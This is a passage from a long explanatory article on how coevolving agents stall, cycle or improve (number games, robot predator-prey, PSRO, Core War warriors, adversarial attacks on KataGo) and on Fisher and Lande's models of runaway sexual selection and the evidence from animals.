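Coevolution can also stall without cycling. In 2001, Richard Watson and Jordan Pollack introduced *number games* to study such failures. Each player is a number or a pair of numbers, and a rule decides who wins, so anyone can see how good a player really is. Richter (2018), in *Coevolutionary intransitivity in games*, calls this the player's objective fitness and calls its score against the opponents it happens to meet its subjective fitness.

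In the simplest number game, the higher number wins. Suppose a population with numbers between 50 and 60 plays against one with numbers between 10 and 20. Every player in the first population wins all its games and every player in the second loses all its games, so a 60 leaves no more copies than a 50, and a 20 no more than a 10. The populations are *disengaged*, meaning that selection no longer favors any member of a population over the others, and mutation moves their numbers at random. If mutations usually do harm, the stronger side gets worse until the two ranges overlap again. Shi and colleagues call this detachment and say it commonly happens when scores become too flat to guide selection or when one side evolves much faster than the other.

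Christopher Rosin and Richard Belew proposed *competitive fitness sharing* in the 1990s to keep the two sides competitive with each other. As Casas explains, each opponent is worth a fixed number of points, which the players that beat it split equally. If ten players beat an easy opponent worth one point, each gets a tenth of a point. The only player to beat a hard opponent gets the whole point, even if it loses to many others. So the few players that can beat a hard opponent survive, which makes that opponent less likely to become unbeatable.

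Over-specialisation requires at least two skills. Suppose each player has a numerical level in two skills, and the game goes to whoever is ahead in the skill where the players differ most. If every opponent is (40, 10), a player at (60, 10) wins because it leads by 20 on the first skill. A mutant at (62, 0) also wins, because it leads by 22 on the first skill and trails by only 10 on the second. Selection therefore favours neither, and the second skill may disappear. Against an opponent at (50, 15), however, the player at (60, 10) wins and the mutant loses.

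If the skill in which two players differ *least* decides the game instead, beating the current champion can make the population worse. Suppose the champion is at (7, 8). A challenger at (3, 9) beats it because they are closest on the second skill, where the challenger is better. A player at (4, 6) then beats the challenger because they are closest on the first skill, where 4 beats 3. This new champion is worse than the original in both skills and would lose to it.

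A population can also stop changing at a low level of skill. Sevan Ficici and Jordan Pollack called this a *mediocre stable state* in 1998. For example, a population of chess programs might all agree to a draw on the tenth move. A mutant that plays on has had no practice at the middle game and usually loses, so it leaves fewer copies than the programs that accept the draw. The population stays stuck because no small change leads to the better players that are possible.

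### Predator and prey robots

In 1998, Stefano Nolfi and Dario Floreano tested whether arms races arise between robots. According to Casas, they evolved neural networks for pairs of small Khepera robots, a predator and a prey. The predator scored 1 if it touched the prey and 0 otherwise, and the prey scored the reverse. The populations could cycle between strategies that gave only a temporary advantage.

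Simione and Nolfi (2019), in *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution*, describe how such a cycle can work. Suppose predators use strategy A, which is good against prey that use B. The prey switch to C, which is good against A, and the predators respond with D, which is good against C. But B is good against D, so the prey return to B and the predators to A. Each switch is an improvement against the current rival, but after four switches both populations are back at their original strategies. Biologists have observed this kind of cycle in side-blotched lizards.

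To tell such cycles from improvement, Simione and Nolfi distinguish three kinds of progress: local progress against current rivals, historical progress against earlier rivals as well, and global progress against all possible rivals, including new ones. To measure historical progress, researchers test current agents against rivals saved from earlier generations. Nolfi and Floreano's master tournament also includes rivals from later generations. A predator from generation 1,000 cannot have adapted to prey from generation 5,000, so if it does better against them than its ancestors did, it has learned something more general. Rivals that evolved in a separate run are a stricter test because they share no history with the agent.

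Simione and Nolfi used these measures to test a method for filtering out changes that help only against current rivals. Each population had 80 simulated robots. Ten robots from one side evolved for 100 generations against ten chosen opponents from the other. The experimenters then tested the original 80 robots and the ten evolved ones against all 80 opponents, and kept the best 80 of these 90. An evolved robot that had got better against its ten opponents but worse against the other 70 would usually drop out. They compared this method with an ordinary version in which every robot evolved against every opponent, running each version five times for 150,000 generations.

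With the filter, the final predators scored about 0.25 against prey of their own generation and about 0.6 against prey from generation 10,000. The final prey scored about 0.75 against predators of their own generation and 0.9 against early predators. The ordinary version showed no historical or global progress, though its robots kept adapting to one another. With the filter, global progress continued up to generation 80,000 for predators and 120,000 for prey.

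Progress was slow, though. Predators from generation 80,000 did significantly better against the final prey than predators from generation 30,000, but not significantly better than those from generation 40,000. With only five runs, the statistical tests could have missed small improvements. Still, the result shows that agents can evolve against current rivals for a very long time without gaining general skill, and that testing them against rivals outside the training set can correct this.

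### Training against the past

The simplest way to stop agents from forgetting how to beat old rivals is to keep those rivals as opponents. Rosin and Belew's *hall of fame* stores the best agent of every generation and tests new agents against the current generation and the stored agents. In rock-paper-scissors, if the stored agents include rock and paper, scissors cannot look like a clean improvement, because it beats paper but loses to rock.

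An archive helps a population keep beating past opponents but may do little to prepare it for new ones. Simione and Nolfi report that when Nolfi and Floreano used a hall of fame with their robots, the robots got better against their archived rivals but were less effective than robots that had evolved without an archive. One reason is that each current rival has less influence on fitness scores as the archive grows. After 1,000 generations, the newest champion is only one opponent in a thousand, so a new tactic barely changes anyone's score. The robots can also overfit to the archive, which contains only a few kinds of strategy.

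*Fictitious play*, which George Brown proposed in 1951, has a player respond to the average of all past play. Suppose a player in rock-paper-scissors starts with rock and switches moves whenever two are tied for best response. It then plays paper twice, scissors three times, rock three times and paper three times. After these 12 moves it has played 4 rocks, 5 papers and 3 scissors. The moves keep cycling, but each one's share of the total approaches a third. The strong player is the mixture of all past versions, since an opponent who knows the current version's move can beat that version every time.

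*Policy-space response oracles* (PSRO) choose the mixture more carefully. Marc Lanctot and colleagues introduced the method in 2017. It works as follows:

1. Play all the strategies found so far against one another and record the results in a table.
2. Find an equilibrium of that table, which is a mixture that none of the strategies beats.
3. Train a new agent to beat the mixture, add it to the set, and repeat.

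PSRO repeatedly adds an agent that beats the equilibrium of the agents already in its set. In rock-paper-scissors, if the set contains only rock, the new agent is paper. The equilibrium of rock and paper is to play paper, so the next agent is scissors. With all three in the set, the equilibrium is to play each a third of the time, which nothing beats, so PSRO stops. When Shi and colleagues ran PSRO on this game, the distance from equilibrium fell from about 0.14 to 0.0007. Fictitious play also stayed very close to equilibrium, but in a version with 100 strategies it ended 4.59 away. For comparison, a player who always makes the same move is 4.61 away from an even mixture of 100 moves.

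An equilibrium mixture guarantees at least a tie on average, but it does not exploit weak opponents. The 2019 paper by Balduzzi and colleagues therefore proposes rectified Nash response, a variant of PSRO that trains each agent in the mixture only against those it already beats or ties with. In rock-paper-scissors, rock would train against scissors but not against paper, because training it to lose less to paper would make it more like scissors and so make the agents more alike. The researchers tested the methods on Blotto, with ten coins and three areas, and on a similar game with continuous choices. With equal amounts of training, rectified Nash response did best and self-play did worst.

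Self-play did poorly partly because it kept only its final agent and discarded useful strategies it had found earlier. When the researchers counted every agent it had produced, self-play slightly outperformed ordinary PSRO in Blotto, though it still came last in the other game.

DeepMind trained AlphaStar, its program for the strategy game StarCraft II, using a population of past and present agents. Bertrand and colleagues recount that AlphaStar's designers found self-play "more forgetful" and avoided cycles by having agents play against all previous players in a league. The league also included *exploiters*, agents trained to find weaknesses in the others instead of playing well in general. Czarnecki and colleagues see the exploiters as an explicit attempt to cover the styles of play that beat one another in cycles.

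### Digital Red Queen

Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Red Queen*, tested how much history matters when a language model writes the competitors. The competitors are short programs, called warriors, that fight in Core War, a 1984 game in which they share the memory of a simulated computer. Each warrior tries to crash the others and be the last one running. It can crash them by overwriting their instructions, since the memory does not distinguish instructions from data. At every time step, the surviving warriors split a fixed amount of fitness. In a two-warrior battle, one that kills its opponent halfway through gets 1.5 points and the opponent gets 0.5.

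The language model, GPT-4.1 mini, wrote new warriors and modified existing ones. The search sorted warriors into many categories by how many parallel threads they started and how much memory they touched, and kept the best one in each. Warriors competed only within their category, so an unusual design could survive long enough to be improved. Without these categories, the search found weaker warriors, especially in later rounds.

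They first evolved warriors against fixed opponents, running 1,000 steps of evolution against each of 294 human-written warriors to find one that beat it. Together, these specialists defeated 89.1% of the human warriors and defeated or tied with 96.3%. But a single specialist defeated or tied with only 27.9% of them on average. The specialists had over-specialised on a fixed test, much as in the number game with two skills.

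In the main experiment, each new warrior had to beat earlier champions. The researchers ran this 96 times, each time starting from a different human warrior, and varied the number $K$ of previous champions that a new warrior had to face. With $K = 1$ it fought only the last champion, and with $K = 10$ it fought the full history. Compared with fighting only the last champion, fighting the full history led to 77% fewer three-way cycles, in which warrior $a$ defeats $b$, $b$ defeats $c$, and $c$ defeats $a$.

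The runs with $K = 1$ still had a form of memory, because every round of evolution started from a pool that included all earlier champions. This may have made cycling easier, since an old champion that could beat the latest one could return with few changes. The comparison therefore measures the effect of testing against old rivals when old designs are always available. The effect might be smaller if the search had to rediscover those designs.

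Kumar and colleagues also tested the champions against 317 human-written warriors that had played no part in their evolution. Champions from later rounds defeated or tied with a larger proportion of these warriors for every value of $K$, including $K = 1$. So the evolved warriors became more general even in runs with many cycles. One of them defeated 80% of the human-written warriors.

The 96 runs also became more alike in behaviour, with the warriors' lists of scores against the 317 human warriors varying less between runs as the rounds went on. Their code stayed about as varied as it was at the start, as measured by text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model computes from each program's text. Kumar and colleagues compare this to the separate evolution of eyes in mammals and insects, where different genes lead to a similar organ.

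The convergence was weak. It appeared only in averages over many runs, and on the fitted trend, full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds. Some of it may also come from the measure, because two warriors that win nearly all their battles will have similar lists of scores even if they win in quite different ways. Text embeddings have the opposite problem, since two programs that do the same thing can be written differently. The experiment gives good evidence that warriors from different runs came to get similar results, but weaker evidence that they came to use a similar strategy.

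### Beating superhuman Go programs

Even a program that has played itself millions of times can have a large weakness. In 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent, which they called an adversarial policy, to beat a frozen copy of KataGo, a Go program that learned mainly by self-play and is much stronger than any human. The adversarial policy won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

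The adversary is weak at Go and loses easily to human amateurs. KataGo beats amateurs but loses to the adversary, so the three form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. In the most effective attack, the adversary lets KataGo build a ring-shaped group of stones and slowly surrounds it. KataGo does not respond until it is too late to save the group. Human experts learned the attack and, without a computer's help, used it to beat KataGo and other superhuman programs.

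This result does not fit easily with the narrow top of the spinning top. Czarnecki and colleagues drew most of their samples from programs that searched to varying degrees, and such a sample is unlikely to include a player who is bad at the game in general but very good at beating one particular champion. Balduzzi and colleagues had noted in 2019 that a player who seems worse than all the others may be part of a cycle that nobody has seen yet, just as rock seems worse than paper to someone who has never seen scissors.

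KataGo's developers and other researchers have since tried to remove the weakness. In 2024, Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences: training KataGo on hand-made positions that contain the attack, repeatedly training it against new adversaries, and replacing its neural network with one of a different design. Some of the defences stopped the known attacks, but all three failed against adversaries newly trained to beat the defended programs. Most of the attacks that worked reliably were new versions of the same encirclement, so training against known attackers had not taught KataGo to handle new ones.

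## Runaway selection in biology: how a trait and a preference grow together

The agents described so far leave descendants by beating their rivals. An animal can also leave descendants because others choose it as a mate. If peahens prefer long-tailed males, those males have more young, even though a long tail doesn't help them defeat other peacocks. Charles Darwin used the term sexual selection for both this kind of choice and fights between males. Grether and Hopkins (2024), in *Sexual Selection and Speciation*, call female choice arguably his most controversial idea and say he seemed unable to explain why females should prefer ornaments. Alfred Russel Wallace, who had arrived at natural selection independently of Darwin, accepted that fighting had produced weapons such as antlers but did not believe that female choice had produced ornaments.

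### Fisher's argument

In the chapter "Sexual Reproduction and Sexual Selection" of *The Genetical Theory of Natural Selection* (1930), Ronald Fisher treated an animal's taste in mates as a trait that evolves like its others. A taste spreads if the animals that have it leave more descendants.

Suppose in some species of bird, males with slightly longer tails fly a little better. A hen that prefers them has sons that fly better, so her preference spreads. Once many hens share it, a long-tailed male both flies better and mates more often. The mating advantage remains after tails have grown past the best length for flying. A hen that now picks a shorter-tailed, better-flying male has sons that most other hens ignore. So the preference for long tails keeps spreading because other hens already have it, which is a case of positive frequency dependence.

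Fisher concluded that the tail and the taste for it would "advance together" at ever-increasing speed. If nothing checked the process, its speed would be proportional to how far it had already gone, so growth would be exponential. He described two checks. The ornament may harm survival enough to cancel its advantage in mating. Or so many ornamented males may die before the breeding season that males are no longer in surplus, and then the hens' preference makes little difference to how many young each male has.

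Fisher expected the stable period after a runaway to last far longer than the runaway itself, so that most living species would have finished theirs. If he was right, biologists should rarely find a runaway in progress, which makes the theory hard to test by watching wild animals. About 50 years passed before anyone turned his argument into a formal model and tested it.

### How choice links a preference to a trait

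The argument depends on genes for the preference and genes for the tail ending up in the same birds, which female choice brings about. Males don't use a preference for long tails, but they inherit the genes for it from their mothers and pass them on to their daughters.

Suppose one gene determines whether a hen accepts only long-tailed mates or mates at random, and another determines whether a male has a long tail. Each bird carries one copy of each gene, inherited at random from its mother or father. At the start, half the birds carry the version for choosiness and, independently, half carry the version for long tails. Choosy hens all mate with long-tailed males, while only half of the other hens do. In the next generation, 69% of the birds with the choosiness version also have the long-tail version, compared with 56% of the rest.

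If only long-tailed males then breed, 55% of the breeding males carry the choosiness version, up from 50% before selection. Choosiness becomes more common although selection did not favour it directly. Biologists call this *indirect selection*.

### The Lande model

Lande (1981), in *Models of speciation by sexual selection on polygenic traits*, analyzed runaway selection on a trait that many genes affect, such as tail length. He assumed that males contribute only genes to their young and that females have many males to choose from.

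Let $z$ be the average male trait, measured from the value that is best for survival. A male's chance of surviving is proportional to $e^{-z^2/2\omega^2}$, so survival falls more slowly away from the optimum when $\omega^2$ is larger. A male at $z = \omega$ survives 61% as often as one at the optimum. Let $y$ be the average female preference. A female mates with a male of trait $z$ with a probability proportional to $e^{yz}$. If $y = 0$, she mates at random, and if $y = 0.3$, each extra unit of the trait makes a male 1.35 times as likely to be her mate.

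A male's expected number of offspring is the product of the two, so it is proportional to $e^{yz - z^2/2\omega^2}$. The slope of its logarithm gives the strength of selection on the trait:

$$\beta = y - \frac{z}{\omega^2}.$$

When $\beta$ is positive, females' preference for larger traits outweighs the loss in survival, and males with larger traits leave more young. Each generation, the averages move by

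$$\Delta z = \tfrac{1}{2} G\beta, \qquad \Delta y = \tfrac{1}{2} B\beta .$$

$G$ is the genetic variance of the trait, or how much males differ in the genes for it. $B$ is the genetic covariance between trait and preference, which is positive when genes for a large trait and genes for a strong preference tend to occur together. The factors of one half appear because only males display the trait, so selection acts on it only through fathers. All females have the same number of young whichever males they choose, so the preference changes only through its covariance with the trait.

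Nothing changes when $\beta = 0$, which means

$$y = \frac{z}{\omega^2}.$$

This is a whole line of equilibria. For any trait value, there is a strength of preference that exactly balances its cost in survival.

To see whether a population near the line returns to it, put the new averages into the formula for $\beta$:

$$\beta' = \Big(y + \tfrac12 B\beta\Big) - \frac{z + \tfrac12 G\beta}{\omega^2} = \beta\left[1 + \tfrac12\left(B - \frac{G}{\omega^2}\right)\right].$$

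If $B$ is less than $G/\omega^2$, $\beta$ shrinks each generation and the population settles on the line. If $B$ is greater, $\beta$ grows each generation and the population runs away, because each unit of growth in the trait adds more preference ($B/G$) than pressure from survival ($1/\omega^2$).

For example, let $\omega^2 = 4$ and $G = 1$, so that the threshold is $B = 0.25$. With $B = 0.1$, $\beta$ shrinks by 7.5% a generation, and with $B = 0.4$ it grows by 7.5%. Suppose that males start at the best length for survival and females have a preference of 0.3:

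| Generation | Trait, $B = 0.1$ | Survival compared with the best | Trait, $B = 0.4$ | Survival compared with the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| 10 | 1.08 | 86% | 2.12 | 57% |
| 20 | 1.58 | 73% | 6.50 | 0.5% |

In the runaway case, males at generation 20 survive about 1/200 as often as they would at the optimum. The equations still predict further growth because they assume that every female finds a mate, no matter how few males survive. Fisher's second check would have stopped a real population well before generation 20.

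The formula for $\beta$ is also an approximation that is most accurate when males vary little in the trait. If the trait has variance $\sigma^2$ among males, the exact value is $\beta$ multiplied by $\omega^2/(\omega^2+\sigma^2)$. This correction slows the change but does not alter the line of equilibria or the runaway condition.

### Why the endpoint is arbitrary

With $B = 0.1$, the population in the table settles at $z = 2$ and $y = 0.5$, where males survive 61% as often as they could. A population that starts with a preference of −0.3 settles at $z = -2$, so its tails are too short by the same amount that the first population's are too long. One that starts at 0.6 settles at $z = 4$, where males survive 14% as often as they could. The three populations live in the same environment and differed at the start only in their preference.

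Even without a runaway, a population can end up with a harmful ornament, because on the line of equilibria sexual selection exactly cancels natural selection against it. Chance can also move a small population along the line, because no force pushes it back to where it was. Two separated populations may then come to prefer such different mates that they no longer interbreed, which is why Lande presented his model as one of speciation.

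The review *Sexual selection and avian speciation* reports that groups of birds in which males and females look very different tend to contain more species. This pattern would fit runaway selection, though how sexual selection and speciation are linked is largely unknown.

In Lande's model, an ornament can run away in either direction, and a population on one side of an unstable line loses its ornament faster and faster. Mead and Arnold (2004), in *Quantitative genetic models of sexual selection*, compare an unstable line to a ball on a ridge and a stable one to a ball in a valley. They reviewed 20 models built on Lande's framework and found that every one could produce a runaway. But they suggest that stable outcomes may be the most common in nature, because these outcomes need less extreme genetic values.

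*The evolution of phenotypes and genetic parameters under preferential mating* reports a similar result from simulations. It tracked the genetic variances that arose as simulated animals chose mates, and used them to test Lande's conditions in each generation from 100 to 10,000. When each female preferred a particular trait value, instead of always preferring a higher one, no run met the conditions for a runaway. Whether Lande's conditions are met therefore depends heavily on the kind of preference females have.

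### One gene for the trait and one for the preference

In 1982, Mark Kirkpatrick analysed a simpler case, in which a male either has an ornament or lacks it, and a female either prefers ornamented males or mates at random. *The Fisher process of sexual selection with the coevolution of preference strength* (Xu, Lerch and Servedio, 2023) describes his model and extends it. The ornament lowers a male's chance of survival by a fraction $s$. If a female with the preference meets one male of each kind, she is $1+a$ times as likely to mate with the ornamented one as with the other.

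Let a share $q$ of the females be choosy. A rare ornamented male is less likely to survive, but if he does, he gets $1+qa$ times as many matings as a plain male. The ornament therefore spreads when

$$(1-s)(1+qa) > 1, \qquad \text{or} \qquad q > \frac{s}{a(1-s)}.$$

If the ornament reduces male survival by 20% and choosy females are twice as likely to pick an ornamented male as a plain one ($a = 1$), a rare ornament spreads only if more than 25% of females are choosy. Rare plain males die out if more than 40% are choosy. Between 25% and 40%, both kinds of male persist in proportions that depend on the share of choosy females, so there is again a line of equilibria.

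Kuijper, Pen and Weissing (2012), in *A Guide to Sexual Selection Theory*, emphasise that the ornament can establish itself only if the preference is fairly common at the start. They also note that the line depends only on $s$ and $a$, while the path to it also depends on how often inheritance separates the two genes.

Mead and Arnold point out that Kirkpatrick's model cannot produce a runaway trait, because a male that has the ornament cannot have more of it. Xu and colleagues therefore asked whether the preference might keep getting stronger, and added a gene that sets its strength, $a$. In their calculations, a stronger preference always replaced a weaker one as long as mutation kept some plain males in the population, so in principle there was no limit to how choosy females would become.

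This selection was very weak. Even when mutation was frequent and the new preference was more than twice as strong as the old one, replacement took thousands of generations. Xu and colleagues conclude that in populations of moderate size, chance would probably outweigh it.

### When choosing has a cost

A choosy female may spend time looking for a mate, expose herself to predators while searching, or fail to mate at all. Lande's model leaves out these disadvantages, and critics attacked it for this early on. Adding even a small disadvantage to being choosy changes the model's outcome a great deal.

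Suppose a preference of strength $y$ reduces a female's fitness by a factor $e^{-cy^2/2}$, and let $H$ be the genetic variance of the preference. Then

$$\Delta y = \tfrac12\,(B\beta - Hcy).$$

The trait stops changing only when $\beta = 0$, and the preference then stops changing only when $y = 0$. The line of equilibria therefore shrinks to one point, where females have no preference and males have the best trait for survival. With $H = 1$ and $c = 0.01$ in the earlier example, where $B = 0.1$, the population still approaches the old line at about 7% a generation. It then moves along the line towards zero at about 0.9% a generation, so the ornament halves roughly every 80 generations.

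According to *Evolution of Female Preferences*, a CSHL Press textbook note on Lande's model, even slight direct selection on the preference moves the population along the model's line of equilibria to the preference that is best for the females' own fitness.

The cost does much less to prevent a runaway in this version of the model, where it raises the threshold for $B$ only from 0.25 to 0.26. A population with $B = 0.4$ would still run away.

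Andrew Pomiankowski, Yoh Iwasa and Sean Nee showed in 1991 how female preferences could last without a runaway, even when choosing leaves females with fewer offspring. Their model includes *biased mutation*, meaning that most mutations affecting an elaborate ornament make it smaller. Suppose that in the example mutation shortens the average tail by 0.01 a generation. Selection has to make up this loss, so at equilibrium $\beta$ is 0.02 instead of zero, and choosy females keep having slightly more attractive sons than other females. This advantage balances the loss of offspring from choosing at a preference of 0.2 and a trait of 0.72, a modest ornament that lowers male survival by about 6%.

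When being choosy about mates reduces fitness, ornaments can also grow and shrink in cycles. Suppose survival is almost the same for all tail lengths near the optimum and falls steeply for longer tails. Almost nothing holds back a runaway near the optimum, so tails grow until they severely reduce survival. Selection against choosiness then slowly weakens the preference, and tails shorten until they are back near the optimum, where the next runaway begins. Mead and Arnold note that such cycles appear in several kinds of model and suggest looking for them by following populations over time.

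How much real preferences reduce fitness is a separate question. Henshaw, Fromhage and Jones (2022) simulated mate choice in which searching reduced fitness but the preference itself did not. A female who compares males already gathered in front of her may lose very little fitness by being choosy.

*The influence of female viability differences on the evolution of mate choice* models a population in which healthier females are more likely to act on their preferences, for example because they can search longer. In this model, preferences for arbitrary traits that harm males evolve easily, even when being choosy lowers a female's fitness.

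### Preferences that depend on which males are around

In Lande's model, a female is born with her preference. Bailey and Moore (2012), in *Runaway Sexual Selection Without Genetic Correlations*, instead let the preference depend partly on the males she has met. Their main example is the field cricket *Teleogryllus oceanicus*. In some populations, a mutation has left many males unable to sing, so how much song a female hears as she grows up depends on the genes of the males around her. Females that have heard more attractive songs become choosier.

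Bailey and Moore measure this influence with a coefficient $\Psi$, which is how much a female's preference rises for each unit of the trait in the males she meets. When males' traits grow by $\Delta z$, preferences rise by $\Psi\Delta z$ in addition to any genetic change. The runaway condition becomes

$$\frac{B}{G} + \Psi > \frac{1}{\omega^2}.$$

A runaway can now happen without genetic covariance ($B = 0$). In the numerical example, $\beta$ grows by 7.5% a generation when $\Psi = 0.4$ and $B = 0$, the same rate that $B = 0.4$ produced before. A negative $\Psi$ works against a runaway. If $B = 0.4$ but $\Psi = -0.2$, $\beta$ shrinks by 2.5% a generation.

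Social influence can also start the process. Suppose longer tails initially help males survive, and trait and preference do not yet covary. In Lande's model the preference does not change, but if $\Psi$ is positive, females come to prefer longer tails as tails lengthen. Bailey and Moore found that their main conclusions still held when choosing mates reduced female fitness.

In crickets from different places, $\Psi$ ranged from about −0.6 to 0.4, so social influence can be strong enough to matter and can differ in sign within a species. These estimates alone don't establish whether any of the populations underwent runaway selection, which also depends on how steeply survival falls as the trait grows. When Bailey and Moore wrote, only three studies had estimated $\Psi$ for sexual selection.

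### Other explanations for ornaments

A female may also benefit directly from choosing well, for example by getting more food for her young. Price et al. (1993), in *Sexual selection when female directly benefits*, contrast this with explanations in which she gains nothing herself, and either the benefit comes through her offspring's genes or her preference is a side effect of selection on something else.

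According to the *good genes* explanation, ornaments show which males are healthy, and females that choose these males have healthier young of both sexes. But an unhealthy male might then be expected to grow the same ornament. In 1975 Amotz Zahavi proposed the *handicap principle*, that ornaments are reliable because they are a burden to the males that grow them. For example, suppose a long tail brings a male 3 extra offspring through mating, but poorer survival loses a strong male 2 offspring and a weak male 4. Growing the tail leaves a strong male with one more offspring and a weak male with one fewer, so a long tail is a reliable sign of strength. Under Fisher's explanation, the tail need not indicate anything except that the male's sons will be attractive.

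Mead and Arnold consider it misleading to present Fisher's process and good genes as alternatives, because mate choice creates a covariance between preference and ornament whether or not the ornament is also a sign of health. They expect good genes to add only a little. The benefit depends on how strongly the female's preference correlates with the male's ornament and the ornament with overall fitness, so it is small if either correlation is weak. If both were 0.2, for example, the correlation between preference and fitness would be 0.04. But Fisher's process is also weak when the covariance between preference and ornament is small.

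Henshaw and colleagues simulated several kinds of ornament in the same population, some arbitrary, some costly handicaps and some honest indicators. All kinds evolved, which fits the view that one animal's ornaments may have different origins.

In 2010, the ornithologist Richard Prum argued that biologists should treat the Lande and Kirkpatrick process as the *null model*, the explanation they assume until evidence rules it out. The process needs only heritable variation in a trait and in a preference, which explanations based on good genes or honest signals also need. So a biologist who finds that females prefer long tails needs separate evidence to conclude that long tails indicate health.

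The main objection to Prum's demand is that choosing a mate may nearly always reduce the chooser's survival or fertility. If it does, a model without this reduction is a poor description of what happens by default, and a model that includes it predicts that ornaments disappear unless something such as biased mutation maintains them. An arbitrary process is also hard to rule out, since a study may fail to find a benefit only because it was too small. Still, Prum's demand is reasonable as a rule about evidence, because a preference alone does not show that the preferred trait is useful.

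### Evidence from animals

Experiments have confirmed that females sometimes prefer extreme ornaments. In 1982, Malte Andersson reported an experiment in Kenya on 36 male long-tailed widowbirds, which have tails about half a metre long. He shortened some males' tails and glued the pieces onto others. The males with lengthened tails attracted more nesting females than males with normal or shortened tails. The preference extended past the lengths that males naturally have, as Lande assumed with $e^{yz}$. But the experiment could not show how the preference evolved, since females that used long tails as a sign of health would also have preferred the lengthened ones.

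The peacock is a less certain example. Mariko Takahashi and colleagues studied free-ranging peafowl in Japan for seven years and in 2008 reported no evidence that peahens preferred males with more elaborate trains.

Breeding experiments can test for the covariance $B$ directly. Gerald Wilkinson and Paul Reillo bred stalk-eyed flies, whose eyes sit at the ends of long stalks, selecting males with relatively long stalks in some lines and relatively short stalks in others. After 13 generations, females from the short-stalked lines preferred short-stalked males, although the experimenters had selected only males. Fisher's argument requires this kind of indirect selection. In 1993, Theo Bakker also reported a positive genetic correlation between the preference and the male ornament in sticklebacks.

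Other species show little or no covariance. Bailey and Moore cite studies of red jungle fowl, collared flycatchers and the fruit fly *Drosophila montana*. They suggest that social influence may explain why such species still have elaborate traits. Alternatively, these species may have already gone through their runaway, in which case their present covariance is weak evidence about the past.

A third kind of test looks at the offspring of attractive males. Fisher's process predicts that their sons will be attractive, while the good-genes hypothesis predicts that their offspring will also survive or reproduce better in general. In 2012, Zofia Prokop and colleagues combined 90 studies of 55 species. They found that attractiveness was heritable but had no association with traits that directly affect fitness, such as lifespan. It was associated with better physiological condition, including immune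 defences, so the evidence against good genes was mixed.

Sons' attractiveness is thus the better-supported benefit, but this alone does not establish a runaway, because attractiveness would also be heritable in a population resting on a stable line of equilibria. To tell the two apart, researchers need estimates of $B$, $G$ and the ornament's effect on survival from the same population. They also need to know how much the preference reduces fitness, but Mead and Arnold knew of no direct measurements of selection on preferences when they wrote their review.

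### Social selection outside mating

Animals choose one another for reasons other than mating. In 1979 and 1983, the biologist Mary Jane West-Eberhard argued that sexual selection is one case of a broader *social selection*, in which animals compete for anything that others control, such as food, rank or a place in a group. This competition can produce extreme signals in the same way that competition for mates does.

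Young American coots have bright orange plumes that adults lack. In a study published in 1994, Bruce Lyon and colleagues trimmed the orange tips from some chicks and found that parents gave more food to the chicks that still had them. The parents' preference depended on how orange a chick was compared with its nestmates. A chick therefore gains by being slightly more orange than the others, even if the parents have no more food to give.

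Trubenová and Hager (2013), in *Social Selection and Indirect Genetic Effects in Structured populations*, use "social selection" more narrowly, for cases in which one animal's trait directly affects the fitness of others. They distinguish this from cases in which the trait changes another animal's behaviour, as male crickets' songs do. Changes in behaviour can produce feedback within a single generation.

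Suppose each member of a group of $N$ animals has an inborn aggressiveness $g$, and becomes more aggressive by $\Psi$ for each unit of aggression in every other member. If all the animals are alike, their aggression $p$ satisfies

$$p = g + (N-1)\Psi p, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = \frac{g}{1-(N-1)\Psi}.$$

With $\Psi = 0.2$, aggression is 1.25 times the inborn level in a pair, 2.5 times in a group of four and 5 times in a group of five. In a group of six it has no finite level. Real animals would exhaust themselves or leave, and Trubenová and Hager note that a single newcomer could make a stable group break up. To an outside observer, the sudden escalation would look much like a runaway, even though no animal's genes had changed.

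The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse proposed in 2007 that runaway social selection helps explain human altruism. People prefer friends, trading partners and spouses who have something to offer and are willing to share it. Generous people therefore get better partners, and people who are good at recognising generosity benefit by choosing generous partners. If the two tendencies reinforce each other, generosity could grow beyond the level that would be advantageous if it did not attract partners.

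Nesse's process differs from Fisher's because the chooser benefits directly. A peahen may gain only attractive sons, but someone who picks a generous friend gets help. This makes the trait less arbitrary and the preference easier to explain, since it benefits the chooser even when few others share it. The argument for an actual runaway is weaker, because it requires the advantage of being generous to grow as the preference strengthens, and to grow faster than what the giver loses. People can also learn from others whom to admire, so the preference could spread with little or no genetic change.

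## Runaway traits in artificial agents

For artificial agents to undergo a runaway like the peacock's, some agents must leave more copies because other agents prefer a trait they have. The preference must be able to change, through inheritance or learning. Growth in the trait must also tend to bring growth in the preference, and vice versa.

Many kinds of competition do not meet this condition, which requires choosers whose preferences evolve. Reynolds's tag-playing programs reproduced by winning games, not by being chosen by other programs. A language model tuned to please a simulated audience is chosen by that audience, but the audience's preferences do not evolve.

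A fixed female preference can still favor a useless trait. If females in Lande's model have a fixed preference of 0.3, and $\omega^2 = 4$ as before, the male trait grows to 1.2 and stops there. Males with that trait survive 84% as often as males with the best trait value for survival. In a runaway, the preference would have grown too, and the trait would have kept growing.

### Simulated mate choice

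Miller and Todd (1993), in *Evolutionary wanderlust*, simulated a population that meets all the conditions. Each of 100 individuals had two inherited traits, such as the size of its antennae and the greenness of its wings, so the population can be drawn as 100 dots on a square map. The simulation joined opposite edges of the map, so an individual leaving at the top reappeared at the bottom.

Each individual also inherited a preference, represented by an arrow. The arrow pointed from the traits of one of the individual's parents to those of its ideal mate, which might, for example, have slightly larger antennae and greener wings than that parent. The individual's willingness to mate was highest at the tip of the arrow and fell to zero a short distance away.

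To produce offspring, the program picked one individual as the mother and another as a possible father. The mother used her arrow to judge him, while the father favoured mates that resembled his own parent, because hardly any individual found a mate when both used arrows. The program multiplied their probabilities of consent to get the chance that they mated. If they failed to mate, the mother tried another father, up to 500 times. Each successful pair had two offspring with recombined and slightly mutated genes.

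The researchers first ran the simulation without natural selection. The population started in the middle of the map with every arrow pointing north-east, and it moved north-east for about 50 generations. Individuals near the tips of many arrows had more offspring, so the population followed the preferences. The preferences also followed the population, because an individual whose ideal mate lay in an empty part of the map rarely found a partner. Around generation 200, mutation and chance began to turn the arrows north and then west, and the population turned with them.

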